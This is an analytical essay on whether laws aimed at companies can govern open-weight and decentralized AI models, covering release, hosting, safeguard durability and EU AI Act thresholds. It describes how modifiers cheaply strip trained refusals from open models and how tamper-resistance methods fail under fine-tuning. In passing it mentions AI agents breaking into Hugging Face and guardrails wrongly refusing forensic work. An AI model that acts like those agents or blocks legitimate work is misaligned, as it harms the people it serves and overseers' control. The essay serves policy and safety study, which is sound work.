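# Whether legal levers aimed at firms reach open-weight and decentralized AI development

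## Open weights, decentralized training and the firms that law can address

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses them, are enough to run it. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and customers use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), a channel that sends their requests to the model and returns its answers.

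Most AI law targets identifiable companies. It requires them to seek permission, pay for harm, or meet conditions before a public body will buy from them. These rules are firm-targeted levers, which work by binding a company that has assets, staff or a market to lose. They suit closed models well because the company the law can reach also runs the model. Once the weights are public, many small, foreign or anonymous actors can run and change the model, and the company may have no part in what they do. How much a lever can still achieve depends on who controls the model at each stage of its development and use.

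### From the training run to a stranger's machine

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro to the public in the autumn of 2026. The first stage of building a model is pretraining, in which a developer adjusts a network's weights until it predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. Whoever controls the hardware and chooses the data controls this stage. Moonshot had already pretrained an earlier model, Kimi K3. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, the company started with K3, replaced some of its layers so that long inputs would take less computation, and trained the result further across hundreds of fields by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

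Developers also use the later stages of training for safety, by teaching the model to decline certain requests or by withholding material they do not want it to learn. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training to limit malicious use, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On Moonshot's own hard cybersecurity test, the finished model solved 81% of the problems, while a version without the restriction solved 90.5%. Refusing a request and lacking a piece of knowledge are both traits, meaning lasting properties of a model that lawmakers may want to change. Up to this point in development, one organisation decides all of a model's traits.

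The developer also decides when to release the weights. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro through its API from 23 October and published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, a release that TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) also covered. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, was more careful with GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners got access at first, in controlled environments. Until a developer releases the weights, it can still monitor the model, correct it or cancel the release.

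A developer that publishes the weights of a model it trained becomes a releaser. Publication also brings in a host, a service that stores models and distributes them to the public. Hugging Face, the best-known host, says it has more than three million public models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. A host can take down its own copy of a model.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it. The most common method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a comparatively small amount of data. Modifiers also merge several models into one or compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, noted that such changes typically take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch.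 The result is a derivative model, which the modifier may post under a new name. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 Hugging Face entries under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose refusals someone has removed. The number of listings is a poor guide to how many people use these models.

The last step is use, where the person running the copy controls everything. But people rarely run the largest models on a laptop at home. The K3.1 Pro file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, and IT之家 concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards basically cannot run it. NTIA noted in 2024 that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so there are firms that can receive takedown demands. By contrast, models with under one billion parameters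 (individual weights) run almost anywhere, and they account for 83% of all-time downloads, according to news.baeke.info's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the host's own figures.

### Why publication cannot be reversed

If Hugging Face deletes a model's page, people who have already downloaded the model still have their copies and can share them by other means. The French company Mistral once published a model, Mixtral 8x7B, without using a host at all. It used BitTorrent, a protocol in which users' machines send files to one another. NTIA cites that case to show why whoever releases a model cannot later revoke access to it.

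The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. According to the paper, the developer of a closed model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model, but these options "are lost permanently" once the model's weights are released.

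A company can monitor use of a closed model because every request passes through its machines. In a case that CBS News describes, this let Anthropic spot and ban accounts whose use might have supported biological weapons work. Requests to a downloaded copy pass only through the user's machines, so the developer that released the model can't see them and has no account to close. It can publish a safer version, but users can keep running the old one.

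A safeguard is any measure in or around a model meant to prevent harmful use, and its location affects whether it still applies once the weights are published. When Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 at the start of November, it reported that the model refused 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three public tests. It also warned, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), that the API's protections do not carry over automatically when customers run the model themselves. The learned refusals are part of the weights, so copies of the model keep them unless someone trains them away, but the filters run only on Mistral's servers.

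Users often want a model that its provider can't control after release. The benefits AISI lists include that data never returns to the provider and that nobody can alter or retire a model on which a user depends. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified the forensic work as an attack. The releaser keeps one source of influence, which is its control over the model it has not yet published. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that countries that build on Chinese models come to depend on the next release far more than on the files they already hold.

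### Open source, many trainers, and two kinds of licence

"Open weights" requires less disclosure than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, also asks developers to describe the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included this description. Its absence hardly matters to someone modifying a model, who can work with the weights alone, but it matters more to an inspector who wants to know what the model learned and from what.

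Decentralized training means training one model on hardware in many places, possibly owned by many parties. An open release has one trainer and many modifiers, so just before publication a single organisation holds the whole model, and a regulator could address that organisation. If the hardware used in decentralized training has many owners and none of them directs the run, there may never be a single organisation to address. A company that spreads a run over its own data centres remains as easy to find as before. A dispersed group can also combine the two arrangements by training a model and then publishing it.

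The word "licence" causes confusion because it covers two unrelated documents. A regulatory licence is official permission to train, release or export a model, and the state punishes those who act without it. A copyright licence sets the releaser's own terms of use. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot's terms for K3.1 Pro allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model. A business that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and products with very large audiences or revenues must display the model's name. Those clauses protect Moonshot's income and its credit for the model. Other releasers do write rules of conduct into their terms, but NTIA found such restrictions hard to enforce, and the releaser, not the public, has to enforce them.

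The regulatory licences under discussion in 2026 mostly concern trade. According to Sharma, the US government was reportedly considering putting Moonshot on its Entity List, which would require licences for the company's imports, while Beijing was weighing export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models.

### Who releases the strongest open models, and how far they trail

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 followed in November, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* described the two releases as a sign that the gap to closed models had narrowed again. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on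 Agent Arena, which ranks models using real users' working sessions. Alibaba's Qwen family is the most common base for derivative models on Hugging Face.

None of these firms has promised to publish the weights of every model. Alibaba kept its November flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). OpenAI, Meta and Google have both open-weight and closed models. So a rule about open release applies to particular models, and a firm can move its best work in or out of the rule's scope.

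The gap between open and closed models depends on the measure. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking skills. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks with five attempts at each, on which the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step intrusion that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these simulations as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on few simulations. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

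AISI added that it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Later evidence suggests they have not done so quickly. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the American leaders. An October entry in *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put open models' cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure does not necessarily mean that the gap has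 widened.

The usual estimate is that open models lag the best models by about four months in general ability, which is probably at the low end. Epoch AI derived this figure from an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. They also note that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones, and the closed laboratories do not always release their best work.

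During this lag, only closed models have a given capability, and the companies that run them can monitor its use and switch it off. If the pattern holds, a rule that applies only to closed developers covers every model with a new capability for a few months, until people can download a similar one. AISI sees the lag as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare.

### What a lever needs in order to work

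Licensing, liability and procurement all require a party that the authority can identify, that has something to lose, and whose actions affect how the model behaves.

If releasing a model requires a regulatory licence, the regulator must know who has to apply before the weights are published, since refusing permission afterwards can't retrieve them. The regulator also needs leverage over the developer. Moonshot has premises in Beijing and paying API customers, so a government with power over either can threaten it. Someone who modifies a model and posts the derivatives under a pseudonym has no premises or customers to threaten, and will not apply.

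Liability deters harm because people expect to have to pay for it. The person who misuses a model is often judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award or impossible to identify and sue. Upstream liability is attractive because it makes the releaser, which is solvent and easy to find, legally responsible for harm that someone else does with its model or a derivative. But the causal chain from the releaser to the harm is longer, because someone else chose to do the harm and a third party may have removed the safeguard that would have stopped it.

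Procurement rules work as a lever only when a seller wants the government's contract. Sharma observes that every restriction on Chinese models that the US Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchasing, where the state can decline to buy or use them. Procurement gives the government less influence over a developer that releases its weights for free, because that developer has less to sell, and the party that signs the contract may be a contractor who downloaded the model like everyone else.

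Each lever can therefore be judged by whom it binds, which trait of the model it changes, and whether the change lasts after others modify the model. Suppose a law required every releaser within its reach to keep cybersecurity data out of training, as Moonshot did by choice. It would bind only those releasers. In Moonshot's own results, a recent build of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the test where K3.1 Pro scored 81%, so a user who wanted the extra skill might only have to pick a different model. The law would change the model's knowledge, but only modestly, judging by Moonshot's figures. Whether the change lasted would depend on how much data and effort a modifier needed to teach the missing material back. A duty to filter requests at the API would instead bind whoever sells access to the model. It would leave the weights unchanged and have no effect on anyone who runs a downloaded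 copy.

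## Which traits of a released model survive modification by others

A rule that binds only the developer releasing a model can affect modified versions only through the traits they inherit. If the law requires a trait that others can remove in an afternoon, the rule affects little beyond the official copy.

Filters that run outside the model disappear as soon as someone runs the weights alone. Refusals that a developer trains into the weights are present in every copy, but modifiers can easily remove them. Adding knowledge that the model never learned in pretraining is harder than removing refusals. General capability is the most expensive trait to create, and nearly every derivative keeps it because it is the reason people build on the model.

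### Filters and refusals

Whoever releases a model can publish filters for requests and answers along with the weights, and some users will want them, but anyone who runs the model can leave them off. In their review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues call these filters trivial to disable and leave them out of their list of safeguards suited to open models.

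Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, measured how often models still refuse unsafe requests after modifiers have tried to remove their trained refusals. The study tested 20 models that modifiers had apparently stripped of refusals and five unmodified ones, using 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulation. On average, the stripped models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. Most of the requests were simple and direct, so the results show how willing the models were to answer, but little about how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

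Safety training can be removed quickly and for little money. Sokhansanj cites one team that, using 2024 technology, removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Another needed about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly everything it had refused. Removal has since come to require less skill too. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, modifiers published about 89 new uncensored models a month until a tool that automates the work appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. These counts are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the listings and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments.

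Removing a model's refusal training usually doesn't damage the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company was about to release. They brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while keeping its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

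### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards survive modification through tamper-resistant training. In one approach, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning achieves less, and repeats. In another, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that its internal processing of harmful subjects is scrambled while its processing of ordinary subjects stays the same. Many of the same techniques are used for "unlearning", which tries to suppress knowledge that a model has already acquired.

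Safeguards are usually judged by how many fine-tuning steps they withstand. In each step, the modifier runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps have been enough to undo the best ordinary safety training and unlearning. Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams attack the same methods, the best last several hundred steps. The two counts aren't directly comparable because a step covers more than one example, but Casper and colleagues treat the outside tests as the better guide. Methods that hold out longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

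Even a large improvement on these numbers might not deter anyone. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they think it unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier. With enough data and training, a modifier can undo any safeguard, so built-in resistance can at most make harmful fine-tuning harder.

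In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel accept that the methods so far either weaken useful abilities or fail under attack, but they think it is far too early to give up on the field, and they ask for more investment. The review gives some reason for hope, since researchers have mostly applied these methods briefly, at the end of training, and a developer might get more from running them for longer or during pretraining. In 2026, though, a law requiring tamper-resistant training would demand something that nobody has yet shown to work against a capable attacker.

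### Knowledge the model never learned

One explanation for these failures is that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but rarely its underlying abilities, so a little more training brings the suppressed abilities back. If so, a developer would do better to keep the unwanted knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text but with different material removed.

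The researchers wanted to keep the model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms from scientific papers on the subject, then flagged every training document containing at least two of them. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, removing 8.42% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final phase that used more specialised data. In a less strict version, a second classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and cleared about half of them. Running both stages of the filter took less than 1% as much computation as training.

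The researchers tested what the filtered models had failed to learn using WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a version that hid the list of choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no overall loss in general knowledge or common sense.

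The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. This ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (fragments of words), and took 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. The filtered models withstood all of it, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had survived. A test with harmless data may matter more in practice. When the researchers fine-tuned models protected by circuit breaking on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. Filtering was the only safeguard in the study that survived this kind of fine-tuning. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore destroy another type of safeguard without meaning to or noticing.

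Filtering information out of a model's training data does not stop the model from using that information when it appears in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models each one with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the supplied text, and combining it with filtering worked better than either safeguard alone, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues are less sure how reassuring this is. Human experts search better than novices, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also search it badly, but as far as they know, nobody has tested that on large models.

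Caution is also warranted because the models were small and deliberately weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the public test. Larger models learn more from less text, so a filter for them might have to catch far more. The 10,000-step figure also comes from the inventors' own attack, and the review, which shares its lead authors with this paper, discounts such evidence for other methods.

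Filtering training data also doesn't work for every trait. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it can keep whole fields of science or engineering out of a model, but has failed on narrower scientific topics and on dispositions such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding toxic language. They list hacking as an open problem because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Consistent with this, Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and found that the model's cybersecurity skill fell only modestly.

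### What expensive fine-tuning added to gpt-oss

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues examined how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could pay for extensive further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. After removing the model's refusals, the team used reinforcement learning to try to maximize one version's ability in biology, with access to a web browser, and another's ability in hacking exercises.

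The biology version improved a lot on some tests. The released model scored zero on one set of long written questions because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above human experts. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the modified model roughly matched o3. It scored about three to five points above a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The hacking version also fell short of o3.

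According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached "High", OpenAI's label for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI also examined whether releasing gpt-oss would advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored about as well.

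The modifiers kept general capability without effort, and even with a very large budget they improved the model mainly in the areas they trained for. This suggests that what a modifier can achieve depends heavily on the starting model. OpenAI's conclusion applies to a 2025 model, and someone who began with one of the strongest open models of late 2026 would start with much more capability. OpenAI had also put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment, which probably left the attackers less to gain. The company was also judging its own product against its own threshold, although it brought in outside evaluators.

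The study also casts some doubt on filtering. OpenAI had screened gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. It had not made that cut for its closed model o4-mini, which scored about the same on general benchmarks. Yet after the team trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on the biology tests as its general ability would predict. OpenAI noted that this might also be mildly reassuring, since an attacker who added the missing biology back might gain little.

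Several differences could explain why filtering worked in one study and made little visible difference in the other. O'Brien and colleagues discarded every flagged document, while OpenAI kept about half the text in the datasets it cut. O'Brien and colleagues also compared models that differed only in their data and safeguards, whereas OpenAI compared two separately built products. Casper and colleagues infer that the result depends on implementation details, which developers seldom publish. A law that simply required releasers to "filter" could therefore lead to a lasting change in the model or almost none.

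For most models, nobody outside the developer can say which traits survive modification. Gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and published no comparable evaluation. They also report that hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, which is roughly consistent with the anti-refusal experiment.

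### Inheritance among the models on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to find out what modifiers change in practice, beyond what laboratory attacks show is possible. A derivative's page often names the model it came from, so they could build family trees spanning several generations. They then compared the metadata of related models, such as their licence, languages and task.

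Models from the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike, on average, than either was like the parent. If the changes had been random, each model would have resembled the parent more than its sibling, so modifiers must tend to make similar changes. They narrow the list of supported languages, usually towards English, and write less documentation. A parent's documentation is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have documentation that contains a phrase such as "automatically generated".

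This evidence concerns how people describe models. Laufer and colleagues did not run the models, so the family trees can't show whether refusals or missing knowledge passed from parent to child. Part of the resemblance between siblings may also come from shared fine-tuning tools, which fill in some of the documentation. The finding still matters for disclosure rules. If the law makes a releaser document its model's risks, that document stays with the parent, and a user who finds a derivative first may see only a thin, machine-written page.

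Copyright licences are the best-documented case of modifiers changing the terms a releaser set. Of about 320,000 pairs of parent models and their derivatives, 15% had different licences. Most changes were from commercial or restrictive licences to permissive ones, which impose few conditions, or copyleft ones, which require derivatives to carry the same open terms. A single ordering of the common licences accounted for 84% of all changes.

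Google's Gemma licence is among the more restrictive. It requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement, and it forbids certain uses, including sexually explicit content. When derivatives of Gemma-licensed models change licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition. Such a change may well breach the original agreement. Laufer and colleagues suspect that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of enforcement. Carelessness would produce much the same pattern, for instance if people pick a familiar licence when they upload a file and never read the original one.

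In the other 85% of pairs, the child kept its parent's licence, so terms of use usually survive when someone modifies a model. But a clause that forbids some use does not change the weights, and it works only on people who read it and expect consequences for breaking it. Someone who downloads a mislabelled derivative may never learn that the clause existed.

Most new derivatives come from a few model families, so a rule on releasers would have the widest reach if it covered those families. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives in Alibaba's Qwen family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 leading language models and found that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Qwen and 11% from Meta's Llama, excluding derivatives with five downloads or fewer and files that only repackage a model. Hugging Face also found that the 200 most popular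 models, about 0.01% of the total, receive 49.6% of downloads. If Alibaba left a field of knowledge out of Qwen's pretraining, and the gap proved as durable as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, most new derivatives would inherit it.

But the choice of base model can change quickly. In January 2024 Qwen had 1% of new derivatives, and Llama's share peaked at 44% that August. Lambert and Brand connect these swings with new releases, and their data contain no sign that safeguards caused them. Still, the swings indicate that modifiers have little loyalty to a base model. A developer that left out something many of them wanted would risk losing them to a rival.

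Many users also never use the original developer's file. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, one such account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Repackaging often leaves a model's traits largely unchanged, but it means the version most people find first may be one that someone other than the developer selected.

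### Whether unwanted safeguards die out

These facts suggest an argument from natural selection. Because modification is cheap, people produce many variants of a model. Users copy the variants they like, and each copy keeps the traits of its original. A safeguard that users dislike should therefore become rare, whatever the law required of the releaser. The argument depends on whether users prefer the variants without the safeguard and whether those variants displace the released model.

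Some users clearly prefer stripped models. 10a Labs identified 3,471 original stripped models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run at home, an average of 2.4 per original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the busiest takes requests from the public, so the copying follows demand fairly directly. Some of the demand is commercial. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%, and other people then repackaged it 73 times.

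People want models without refusals for different reasons. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use models stripped of refusals and classified 25% as malicious by design, meaning they were for hacking, fraud, malware or similar purposes. The rest could serve good or bad ends. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. Some of this demand exists because refusals get in the way of legitimate work, as they did for Hugging Face's investigators.

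Estimates of this group's size vary. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words suggesting that a model's refusals had been removed, such as "uncensored", and found 8,608 listings with 43.1 million downloads in total by September 2025. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular model with its refusals intact, had 38.4 million on its own. Lambert and Brand counted about 650 million downloads for the Qwen and Llama families together at about the same time, fifteen times the total for Sokhansanj's list.

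Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a much higher number in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime. They trained a classifier to recognise stripped models and identified 11,598, which averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Lambert and Brand's download total for all leading language models in March 2025, when the list of stripped models ends, was only 339 million. Taken at face value, the two figures would mean that stripped models make up a substantial part of open-model use.

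What the classifier counted may explain part of the difference. The tenth most downloaded model on the list, StarChat-β, had 2.6 million downloads, but its name does not indicate that it lacked refusals. People may have picked such models for other reasons. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, since automated systems download the same file repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

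Evidence from hosted services suggests more strongly that people use the default version of a model. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many providers. Someone who uses an open model through a service like this gets whatever version the provider runs, which seems almost always to be the official one.

Convenience also affects which stripped models people choose. Dolphin, one family of these models, powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found, mainly because it comes ready to install in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025 as Ollama matured, months before the automated tool made stripped models plentiful, so ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the number of variants available.

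The selection argument therefore fails as a prediction about models in general. A copy with its safeguards removed doesn't displace the original, which stays online with its safeguards intact and keeps most of the users who never think about removing them. Even a removable safeguard can do much good against harms that arise when very many people use a model casually, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to someone in distress, because most people will leave the safeguard in place.

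The argument is much stronger for rare and severe misuse. A person who wants help with an attack needs only one copy with the refusals removed, however many other people keep them. Protection then depends on how hard the trait is to undo. On present evidence, only the absence of knowledge is hard to undo, and only in some fields.

A safeguard that proved hard to remove would also influence which model families people chose to modify. Sokhansanj found that Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% of models stripped of their safeguards before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions, and suggests that Phi's safeguards may be unusually hard to remove. Phi may instead have become less popular. But if the safeguards explain the decline, people who wanted a stripped model used Qwen or Gemma instead, whose shares of the stripped models rose over the same period.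 A durable safeguard in one developer's models would then protect little more than those models, unless developers of comparable models adopted it too.

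## Safety duties at release, and who counts as the developer

A law that imposes safety duties on AI developers must define which models it covers and who counts as the developer when several people have worked on the same model. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly settled both points by the amount of computation used in training, which is fairly easy to measure. But removing a model's safeguards takes hardly any computation, so almost everyone who does it falls outside these laws.

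### The two thresholds in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for the products that companies build on them. The duties for models fall on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be based anywhere and can give the model away. But the model must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, which may exclude someone who uploads a model purely as a hobby.

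The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic calculation, and 10^23 is roughly the number developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model that exceeds this figure but can only transcribe speech doesn't count. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

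This first threshold already leaves out most of what is on Hugging Face. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not?*

Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If the model is open source, the provider has to produce only the copyright policy and the summary. The Commission reasons that an open release already makes a model fairly transparent but reveals little about its training data.

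To qualify for this exemption, an open-weight model must have a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without paying. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but a licence doesn't qualify if it permits only research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro probably don't qualify, because they require a separate agreement for large commercial sellers.

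The second threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies the model as having systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The open-source exemption doesn't apply to these models. A provider may argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to drop the classification. This is especially sensible for open-weight models, because other people can remove the safeguards.

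The duty to reduce systemic risk lasts for the model's whole lifecycle, including after release, when a releaser can no longer monitor or update downloaded copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, acknowledges this difficulty. For open models, the code puts more weight on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. So in practice, a releaser has to do most of the useful risk reduction before publication.

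### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the Act, someone can turn an existing model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act doesn't specify when that person takes over the provider's duties. The European Commission says this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It takes it as a sign of such a change if the modifier used more than one third of the computation that went into training the original.

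A modifier who crosses that line owes duties only for the modification, and can meet some of them by adding to the existing documentation. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties. Many modifiers won't know how much computation the original took. If they can't estimate it, the Commission sets the line at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

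Suppose a company fine-tunes a systemic-risk model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and can't find out how much computation the original took. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the text through the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The company therefore uses about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

A third of 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^24, nearly 80,000 times the company's figure. Even if the original model had no systemic risk and the lower threshold applied, that threshold would be about 800 times the company's figure.

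If the company does know the original figure, the size of the model cancels out, because both the original training and the company's own take six operations per parameter per token. To become the provider, the company would have to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or ten trillion for a model first trained on 30 trillion.

The same gap appears in cost. If a high-end GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the company's fine-tuning takes about 29 hours on one GPU and costs about $60. Reaching a third of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $4.6 million, which is the kind of budget OpenAI assumed a well-equipped attacker would have when it tested gpt-oss. Attacks on safeguards usually need far less. The long fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens. On a 70-billion-parameter model, that would take about 1.3 × 10^20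 FLOP, some 26,000 times less than a third of 10^25.

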